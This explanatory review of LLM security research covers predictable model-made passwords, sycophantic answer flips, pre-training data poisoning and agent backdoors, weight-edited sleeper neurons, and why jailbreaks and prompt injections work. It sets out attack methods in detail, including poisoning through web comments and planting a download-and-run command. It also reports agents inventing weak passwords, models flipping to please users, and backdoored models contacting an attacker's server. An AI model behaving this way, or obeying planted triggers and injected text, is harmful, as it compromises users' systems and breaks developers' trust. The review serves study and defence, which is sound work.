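Suppose that one password has a probability of 0.36, as in the sample of 50, and generously assume that the remaining 0.64 is spread evenly over all the others. The most likely password contributes 0.36 × 1.47 = 0.5 bits. Each of the others has a probability of about 0.64 × 2^−98, so together they contribute 0.64 × 98.6 = 63.1 bits. The total entropy looks high, at about 64 bits, even though an attacker's first guess succeeds 36% of the time. Min-entropy is a better measure for this purpose because it depends only on the most likely password. Here it is −log₂ 0.36, or 1.5 bits.

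The real distribution is much worse than this assumption, because the other passwords also resemble one another. VPN Central's *LLM-Generated Passwords Show Predictability, Repetition, and Low Entropy Flaws* puts the entropy of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords at 27 bits, or about 134 million possibilities. Ordinary password-strength checkers miss this problem. Several rated one of Claude's passwords at about 100 bits because they score the characters in a password without accounting for the model that produced it.

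An attacker can exploit this by asking the same model for thousands of passwords and trying the most frequent ones first. The victim may not know that a model chose the password. Irregular found that coding agents put such passwords into configuration files while setting up databases, even when the developer had not mentioned passwords. Some agents often generated a properly random password when asked for a "secure" database server, but could use one the model had made up when asked for a server and then a root user.

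### Do these traits come from pre-training?

Dialect prejudice appears in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which had no training with human feedback, so it most likely comes from pre-training. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models produced sentences that favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did.

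The pattern is reversed for random choices. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that base models were better at producing random numbers, while models with post-training tended to choose 7. Much of the predictability of model-made passwords may therefore come from post-training. Attacks written by models show a similar sameness. The evidence on where invented package names come from is indirect. Five models from four companies invented the same 104 names, which suggests a common source in public text or naming conventions, but post-training methods may also have become more alike.

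*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of models before and after post-training. The researchers gave identical prompts to the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models. Each prompt was a multiple-choice question, shown with and without a misleading cue. They studied seven kinds of cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact, or a set of wrongly solved examples. They counted a flip each time a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the wrong answer the cue suggested when it was present.

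| Model | Flips by base model | Flips by tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These counts exclude questions that a model gets wrong without any cue, so a model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer chances to flip. Flip rates correct for this because they are the share of correctly answered questions on which the model flips. Gupta and colleagues had stage-by-stage data only for OLMo 2, whose developer published the model at each stage of training. Its flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the largest change between any two stages.

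Since the prompts were identical and the tuned model started from the base model's weights, something in the fine-tuning must have caused the change, but the comparison cannot show what. The model may have learned to trust users, or simply to make more use of everything in its prompt.

It also doesn't show that pre-training contributed nothing. The same fine-tuning might have had a smaller effect on another base model, which researchers could test by swapping the fine-tuning data between models, as Itzhak and colleagues did for cognitive biases. A base model might also rarely flip because it is bad at following this kind of question. The experimenters therefore looked for signs of the cues in the base models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, and found weak ones. The clearest sign came from the user's plain suggestion of an answer, which partly fits the finding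 by Yao and colleagues that base models defer to claims in a prompt. The two studies' results on behaviour still conflict, perhaps partly because a cue can raise the probability of a wrong answer without making it the most likely one, which would not count as a flip.

Another problem with comparing base and tuned models is that post-training may already have influenced the base model. Qwen's base model followed the cues about as readily as tuned models do. Its developer had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pre-training data and write some of it, so the base model may have picked up habits from their post-training. Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation.

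### Reducing these traits

To reduce dialect prejudice, Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the dialect and standard English versions of a tweet the same score, the one it had originally given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the average gap between their scores shrank for only half of the traits. When it compared them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Prompting a model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results varied more from run to run.

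Fine-tuning has been more successful with a simpler preference. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Bioalignment*, found that Llama 3.2 3B rated synthetic solutions to engineering problems as more likely to succeed than biological ones, by 0.14 on a probability scale. Fine-tuning the model on papers about biological engineering reduced the gap to 0.01. But the test measured the model's stated estimates, so it does not show that the model would choose differently when doing engineering work.

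Gupta and colleagues tried to correct answers that misleading cues had flipped by changing the models' activations directly. They computed the average difference between activations when a model flipped and when it resisted, then subtracted a multiple of that difference while the model answered. This corrected only 7–20% of the flips and preserved at least 90% of the answers that had resisted the cue. A random change of the same size corrected under 5% of the flips, so the method clearly affects the right part of the computation.

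Invented package names are easier to reduce because software can check them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared several methods on eight models, some of them very small. Without a defense, 24.7% of the Python packages the models named did not exist. Giving the models retrieved information cut this to 11.5%. Always choosing the most likely token cut it to 19.3%, but this also makes the remaining invented names more predictable, which helps an attacker. DoLa, a decoding method meant to make answers more factual, raised the rate to 32.3%. The number of packages named varied widely between methods, so small differences in these rates mean little.

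*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes eliminating invented package names by checking names while the model generates them. But a check that only tests whether a package exists will fail once an attacker has registered the name. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, therefore added a classifier that evaluates a package using its name and registry data. Half of the names their system flagged already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so an existence check alone would have passed them. A company can avoid much of this risk by letting its agents install only packages from an approved list, but someone has to review each new package.

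A coding agent can fully avoid predictable passwords by calling a cryptographic random number generator, which takes a single command and makes the result independent of the model's prior. However, agents do not always do this. When Irregular asked Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, to "generate" a password, it usually called such a generator, but when asked to "suggest" one, the model invented it. Raising the temperature helps little, since even at Claude's maximum setting the most common password came up twice in ten runs. Developers can avoid the problem by having their own setup scripts create every password and key.

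## Can an outsider plant hidden behaviour in a model through its training data?

An outsider can publish text intended to change how a future model behaves, which is called data poisoning. In laboratory experiments, 250 documents were enough to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. A much larger number of documents made an AI agent issue a command that would run an attacker's program on its user's computer, even after the usual post-training. In both cases the researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them there.

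### From a web page to a deployed model

Poisoning a model through the web takes five steps:

1. The attacker publishes text that links a trigger to the behaviour they want.
2. A crawler, which is a program that downloads web pages in bulk, copies the pages.
3. The developer extracts the main text from each page and filters out spam, unwanted languages and poor writing.
4. Pre-training adjusts the model to predict whatever text remains. If the same kind of text always follows the trigger, the model lowers its loss by making that text more probable after the trigger.
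5. The developer turns the base model into a product through post-training, usually on more carefully chosen data. The attack succeeds if the trigger still brings out the behaviour.

The attacker controls only the first step and has to guess how the developer will carry out the others. But the developer doesn't know the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test.

Early work on the first three steps looked at a few well-known sources. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could edit Wikipedia or buy expired web addresses that published datasets still point to. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines comment sections, which appear on all kinds of ordinary websites.

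They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in many training corpora, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real websites, they swapped their own text for existing comments in the saved copies, then processed the copies with the tools that produced Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed every filter. The chance that a random page would carry a planted comment into the corpus is therefore

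0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus. Skipping pages without comments would reduce that to about 6,300 posts, which a program could make automatically.

The true chance is probably lower. The estimate treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, but in a larger sample only 23% of such pages had a form that accepted posts without an account. Some sites also block automated posting in ways that can't be seen in a saved page. Other developers' crawlers and filters may let through more or less than Dolma 3's.

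Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of planted text more often than others. In tests by Graf and colleagues, a claim that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while strings of random characters survived in only 1.2%. In documents meant to plant a jailbreak, the harmful answer survived 70% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%. Rewriting would therefore stop many backdoors that depend on strange strings, but not most false claims in ordinary language. Advertisements were useless for poisoning. The researchers found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in saved pages, because adverts load only after the crawler has copied the page.

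### How many documents does it take?

Researchers used to describe the attacker's task as controlling a certain share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues planted several kinds of behaviour by poisoning 0.1% of the training data. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 15 billion tokens, more than most attackers could publish. If success depends on the share, larger models should be safer because they train on more text.

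Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by fixing the number of documents instead. They pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each of these eight setups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

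Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The goal was to make a model write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. An attacker could use this to stop a model from giving useful answers about a subject. The researchers chose this behaviour mainly because they could measure it in a base model without post-training.

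They measured how unpredictable the gibberish was by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

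The poisoned data made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model. The backdoor worked about equally well in both, even though the smallest model's share was more than 20 times larger.

A likely reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't contradict the backdoor. If the trigger appears in only 250 documents and gibberish follows it in all of them, then gibberish is the best prediction after the trigger, whether the rest of the corpus has a million documents or a billion.

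Training on clean text can still weaken a backdoor. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of Pythia 6.9B and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, even though their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. Once almost every triggered output switched language, they continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned samples, though they did not find out why. A backdoor that a model learns early in pre-training may therefore fade before pre-training ends.

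The number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success rate.

### Planting an action in an agent

A poisoned agent can do more harm than a model that writes gibberish, because running the wrong command can give an attacker control of a computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant such a command using pre-training data alone. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poison making up 0.1% of the total. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through supervised fine-tuning, preference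 optimisation and reinforcement learning, all on clean data.

The planted command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Because the attacker can replace the script at any time, this one fixed command allows many different attacks after the model is in use.

The experimenters compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might exist on Anthropic's computers. The attacker doesn't have to place this trigger, since the agent may come across it during normal work, and security software cannot simply block a company's own folder names.

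They also compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations stated the link between the trigger and the command in ordinary technical prose, such as a software manual or a note describing a code change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both kinds, varying the subject and style so that the models would learn the link rather than the wording.

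Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, declarations led to at least one success in 32 samples on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare trigger, the figures were 10.5% for declarations and 0.0% for demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of reply, which clean conversations later overwrite, while a declaration teaches something more like a fact, which post-training does not correct. The demonstrations were also at a disadvantage because the experimenters left out the finished agent's conversation format, assuming that the attacker would not know it. An attacker who guessed the format might do better.

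These are the results for declarations after all post-training, averaged over three training runs:

| Trigger | Model size | Prompts with at least one success in 32 samples | Successful samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare | 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4B | 10.5% | 1.8% |

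The two measures can differ greatly. If every sample had an independent 8% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − 0.08)^32 ≈ 0.93.

An attack could therefore score 93% and still usually fail on any single try. This attack was much stronger than that. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command in about half of all samples.

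With the rare trigger, the successes were concentrated on a minority of prompts, where the model produced the command repeatedly. If every sample had the same 1.8% chance of success, 44% of prompts would have had at least one success in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did. The share of prompts with at least one success is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can reach many users, but the rate per sample is more relevant to a single user making one request.

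The gap between the triggers probably overstates how much more dangerous an ordinary string is. The experimenters tested the ordinary trigger with requests to set up software, some of which mentioned a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to such a request. They tested the rare trigger with unrelated tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything.

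The backdoor was well hidden. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command and performed about as well as clean ones. When the experimenters replaced the rare string with a harmless identifier, at most 0.06% of samples contained the command. Clean models never produced it, even with a trigger present. But the paper doesn't describe testing a poisoned model on the setup requests with another company's path, so it is less certain how specific the ordinary trigger is.

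With either trigger, the attack succeeded more often in larger models, which Hu and colleagues take as a warning about much larger commercial models. But they tested only three sizes, and results varied widely between training runs. With the ordinary trigger, success rates for the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

### Does the number or the share of documents matter?

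Hu and colleagues' 0.1% poison share was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, with one training run for each combination. The last column again shows the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 samples.

| Model size | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of corpus | Success after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
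| 4B | Rare | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4B | Rare | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4B | Rare | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7B | Rare | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 0.6B | Rare | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | Ordinary | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.0% |
| 4B | Ordinary | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |

The 1.4% result shows that 2,500 documents can have an effect that survives all of post-training, although only 0.07% of individual samples contained the command. With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs, which covered both triggers and all three sizes.

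The number of poisoned documents and their share of the training data don't fully explain the results in the table. Three models trained on 50,000 poisoned documents had success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, and the most vulnerable had neither the highest share of poison nor the most parameters. Chance differences between training runs are probably large. The main experiment can't show whether the number or the share matters either, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same share of poison, so the number never varied independently of the share.

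The result of zero with 250 documents does not contradict the earlier finding, because the two experiments differ in several ways:

- Souly and colleagues' documents were about eight times as long. At roughly 200 tokens each, 250 of Hu and colleagues' documents contain only about 50,000 tokens of poison.
- Almost any nonsense counts as success for a gibberish backdoor, while the agent has to reproduce a particular web address inside a working command.
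- Souly and colleagues tested base models, while the agents went through three further stages of training.

The planted behaviour probably affects how much poison an attacker needs, but these two papers don't show how much of the gap it explains. A direct test would plant both behaviours in the same models, with documents of equal length, and measure them before and after the same post-training.

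Graf and colleagues provide some evidence on a third kind of behaviour. They poisoned small models, without using a trigger, with claims that one company was better than a rival, for example that Boeing was better than Airbus. They then checked how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean text also discusses these companies, so it might dilute the poison and make the share of poisoned text in the training data matter more than the number of poisoned documents.

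Their results can be rearranged to compare models trained on similar amounts of poisoned data. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which gives the following totals for base models.

| Model size | Share of tokens poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference for the attacker's company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709M | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
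| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709M | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

A tenfold difference in the poison's share of the training data had little effect when the number of poisoned tokens was about the same. This supports Souly and colleagues' conclusion for a behaviour quite unlike producing gibberish. However, the larger model may learn more from each document, which could make up for the dilution. The poison and the test also shared a distinctive question-and-answer layout, which may have worked somewhat like a trigger.

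It matters a lot to a developer whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus. If 250 documents are enough for a corpus of any size, 6,300 comments might be enough. But if an agent backdoor needs 0.1% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the attacker must get about 75 million documents of 200 tokens each past the filters.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

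Souly and colleagues did not post-train their models, and they describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors persist as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues had found that gibberish backdoors from pre-training survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation in models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the best-known study of persistence, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Larger models were more likely to keep it. But Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, so their result does not show whether backdoors from poisoned web data would persist.

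In Hu and colleagues' experiment, post-training made the backdoor much easier to trigger. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter base model produced the planted command at least once in 32 samples on 30.2% of prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, it did so on 92.0%. With the rare trigger, the share rose from 0.4% to 13.1%. The base model had not learned the conversation format used in the test, and fine-tuning taught it to answer requests with commands, including the planted one. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore miss the backdoor even if they knew the trigger.

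Preference optimisation then left the backdoor almost unchanged, at 91.3% with the ordinary trigger. This seems to conflict with *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found that clean preference training reduced a backdoor's success to nearly zero. The researchers had planted that backdoor during supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough to make the models comply with over 90% of harmful test requests containing the trigger.

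Both groups took their clean preference data from the same public collection, released by Anthropic, so a plausible explanation for the difference in results is that they planted different behaviours. Training on this collection makes models prefer harmless replies in conversations about harmful subjects. It therefore discourages complying with harmful requests, which is what Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made a model do. The same data would have much less effect on the command an agent chooses when someone asks it to set up a server. The two groups also planted their backdoors at different stages and used different training settings, so this explanation needs a direct test.

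A backdoor can persist even when its success rate is near zero. Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the second stage of training, using the same trigger. In one version, this stage trained a reward model to score answers as people would, then used reinforcement learning to raise the main model's scores. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on its own. Combined with the earlier poison, it restored the backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters. Some trace of the backdoor must have survived the first stage in those larger models. The later poison largely failed to restore the backdoor when the researchers added a clean round of preference optimisation between the two poisoned stages, so more clean training can evidently do more than hide a backdoor.

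Clean training can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to forward users' questions to an attacker's server, which sent back correct answers. They kept the effect weak enough that the models contacted the server on at most 0.2% of prompts. After ordinary reinforcement learning with clean questions and an unmodified scoring system, the models contacted it on 40–98% of training prompts and 13–30% of prompts from other datasets.

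The increase comes from the training method, which samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Suppose a model gives four answers to a hard question. Three are its own wrong attempts and score 0, while the fourth uses the server and scores 1. The fourth answer is above the average of 0.25, so training makes the model more likely to contact the server on similar questions, which produces more such answers to reinforce.

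This also explains why the effect starts late. Qwen3-8B produced 64 answers per training step, so even at a rate of 0.2% it would contact the server only about once every eight steps. The rate stayed at zero for 144 steps and then rose steeply. When the initial backdoor was weaker, 600 steps of the same training had no such effect.

The attack works only if the model has internet access during training, the server stays online, and the server's answers are better than the model's own. In the experiment, the server had the correct answer to every training and test question, which a real attacker could not count on.

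Once a model relies on the server, the attacker can also use the replies to teach it other things. When the replies included advertisements for a brand of 3D printer, Qwen3-8B recommended that brand in 68% of relevant answers, up from 7%, even when it did not contact the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisements because its safety training had taught it to reject such requests, but it still forwarded the questions because this looked like ordinary tool use.

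The finding about reinforcement learning fits Hu and colleagues' results, in which agents gained no reward for running the attacker's command and reinforcement learning changed the attack's success rate only slightly. Later training generally seems to remove a backdoor when the training discourages the planted behaviour, preserve it when the training has little to do with that behaviour, and strengthen it when the training rewards that behaviour. Nobody has yet shown that reinforcement learning amplifies a backdoor from pre-training, although the mechanism does not depend on how the model first learned the behaviour.

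The effect of model size is unresolved. Larger models kept more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment, but in Graf and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning removed more of the planted preference from larger models. At the highest rate of poisoning, the smallest model kept 7.4 of 18.6 percentage points, while the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. The preference had no trigger, so ordinary training conversations may have affected it more directly than they affect behaviour tied to one string. Graf and colleagues' largest model also had only 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 4 billion for Hu and colleagues' largest.

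### Poisoned models for download

An attacker who publishes a model, or gains access to someone else's, can train a backdoor in directly, without having to get poisoned data past a crawler, and check that it works before anyone downloads the model. *BadPre* (2021), an early example by Kangjie Chen and colleagues, put backdoors in pre-trained models without targeting any particular later use. The backdoors remained when others adapted the models to new tasks. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, points out that a backdoor in an agent's model can stay inactive until the agent reaches a particular prompt or stage of using a tool.

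An attacker may be able to plant hidden behaviour without any training. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated a method called Lazarus, which edits a finished model's weights. A neuron is a small unit of the model that responds to certain patterns in the input, and some neurons in a large model are almost never active. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), changing fewer than ten neurons created a backdoor in a capable agent. The edited neurons detect the trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. In an example from Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the backdoor activates when the date changes during a routine task, and the agent then downloads and runs the attacker's code with whatever permissions it already has.

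This attack avoids the uncertainty about how many documents an attacker needs, but the attacker must be able to change the stored weights. A stolen account or compromised storage system could allow that, so companies that train their own models are exposed as well as those that download them. Microsoft had not seen criminals use the method. Reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals, which a company may not have if the publisher itself planted the backdoor.

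Attackers can also plant hidden behaviour through the data used to train agents. Developers often fine-tune an agent on public datasets or on recordings of a stronger model at work. An attacker can poison those recordings by tampering with the environment where that model works. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how both poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

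## Why can a hostile prompt change what a model does?

An attacker with no influence over a model's training can still write text that the trained model will read. A jailbreak is text meant to get past the model's refusals, and a prompt injection is text meant to take control of the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call an injection indirect when it arrives in outside content such as a web page or email. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are both possible because a standard model has no built-in rule that gives the developer's words more authority than a stranger's.

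### One stream of tokens

A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a standard model gives a token the same embedding wherever it occurs, so the word "delete" starts with the same embedding in a user's command as in a web page the user wants summarised. Chat software puts markers called role tags around each passage to identify its source as the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself, but these tags are only more tokens in the model's input.

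In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that a passage's style can matter more than its tags. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to identify which tags surrounded a passage. They trained it on ordinary web text and put each passage inside every kind of tag, so the probe could not use the wording as a clue. When they then put real users' messages inside the tags for tool output, the probe still gave the user role a probability of 76–88% across four models, and never gave the tool role more than 20%.

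The same measure predicted whether attacks would work. The researchers hid a command in web pages telling an agent to upload a private file. They framed the command in 212 ways and made 1,000 attempts. The attack worked in 2% of attempts in the group where the command scored lowest on the probe for resembling a user's message, and in 70% in the group where it scored highest. Another attack imitated the notes that reasoning models write before answering. It succeeded on about 60% of harmful requests across six OpenAI models that almost always resisted standard jailbreaks. When the researchers reworded the fake notes to remove the model's usual style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

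Probes that Zverev and colleagues trained on a standard model could reliably tell instructions from data after several layers of processing. The information may therefore be present but have too little influence on the output. Ye and colleagues go too far in concluding that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. A probe can show that style and tags affect the same activations, but that does not rule out the tags leaving some other trace.

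Even knowing the source of a passage would not settle how a model should treat it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks when a company will release its next model. The question is data to report if the user wants a summary of new emails, but it becomes a request to act on if the user asks the agent to reply to them, and it may then conflict with a company rule against sharing project details.

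### Two explanations of jailbreaks

A jailbreak can work without a false identity, because users are entitled to give instructions and some instructions defeat the model's safety training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why they do.

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, but a prompt can make these objectives compete. For example, an attacker can ask for an answer that opens with enthusiastic agreement. Refusals rarely follow such openings in the pre-training text, and refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so a model that starts this way tends to comply.

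Mismatched generalisation arises because safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than pre-training. GPT-4 had learned to follow requests written in a common computer encoding, but its safety training probably included few harmful requests in that form. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not understand the encoded requests, so this weakness appeared only when models became more capable.

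Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on 32 harmful requests. Asking GPT-4 to begin its answer agreeably worked on 7 of them, compared with 2 when it was asked to begin with a neutral greeting. Forbidding the usual refusal phrases worked on 8, and reversing those rules worked on none. These comparisons support the first explanation, but the numbers are small. Combining several techniques worked on 94% of requests with GPT-4. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude v1.3.

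They argue that larger models will not solve either problem. Safety training commonly penalises a model for moving too far from its pre-trained probabilities, so the conflict is part of the training method. Safety training must also cover each new ability a model gains. But they had no access to the companies' training data and describe their confirmation as indirect.

Later work has added support for this explanation but has not confirmed it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually, and reports evidence for mismatched generalisation. However, a compound attack can also increase the conflict between competing objectives, so its success does not show which cause is responsible. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two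 causes a hypothesis and the reasons for failure insufficiently understood.

### How a prompt shifts the odds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical argument that prompts can always bring back behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. They treat a model as a mixture of two components, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

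P(text) = α P₋(text) + (1 − α) P₊(text)

Here α is the weight of the bad component before the model reads any prompt. A prompt changes the weights according to how likely each component was to produce it:

odds after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

A prompt changes a model's output according to Bayes' rule, much as a reader might work out which of two people wrote a letter. Each sentence that one person is more likely to have written raises the odds of that person being the author, and the model then continues the text more as that person would.

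Suppose α is 0.001, so the odds start at 1 to 999, and each sentence of a hostile prompt is twice as likely under the bad component. The odds then double with every sentence.

| Sentences in prompt | Odds of bad component | Its weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 to 999 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 999 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 32,768 to 999 | 97.0% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 999 | 99.9% |

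The odds are about even after ten sentences. If better safety training made the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, cutting α to one in a million, the attacker would need about twenty sentences, only ten more than before.

The theorem gives a prompt length, in sentences, that is enough to bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to 1:

length = (1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

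β is a lower bound on the average log-likelihood ratio per sentence. In the example, β is ln 2, or 0.69, and with ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 15 sentences. Some defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but do not prevent the attack. If the developer samples n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the required length grows by (ln n)/β, which is four sentences for 16 answers. Protective instructions at the start of the input increase the required length roughly in proportion to their own length.

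Wolf and colleagues tested the argument on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable, as a stand-in for the bad component, and fed its output to the original chat model. Their fitted curve predicted a change after about three sentences, and the chat model's behaviour deteriorated at about that length. The pre-trained model's β was about one-fifth as large, so they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

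### What the theorem leaves open

Splitting a model into two components assumes very little, since any probability distribution can be split this way. The theorem's main further assumptions are that the bad component stays bad whatever text it is given, and that each new sentence adds evidence for that component. Safety training could undermine the second assumption. If a model learns that hostile messages usually come before refusals, such messages also become likely under the well-behaved component, and the ratio between their likelihoods under the two components moves towards 1.

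Experiments support the idea that examples shift the odds, but not that each example multiplies them by the same ratio. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a particular personality, such as a narcissistic one. The model's chance of answering in the same way followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. A Bayesian model predicted these chances closely, with a correlation of 0.98 on data not used to fit it. But the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples.

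If the evidence in the worked example grew with the square root of the number of sentences, reaching even odds would take about 100 sentences instead of ten. The square root is only an illustration, and Bigelow and colleagues mostly measured yes-or-no answers about personality, which are very different from detailed help with a crime.

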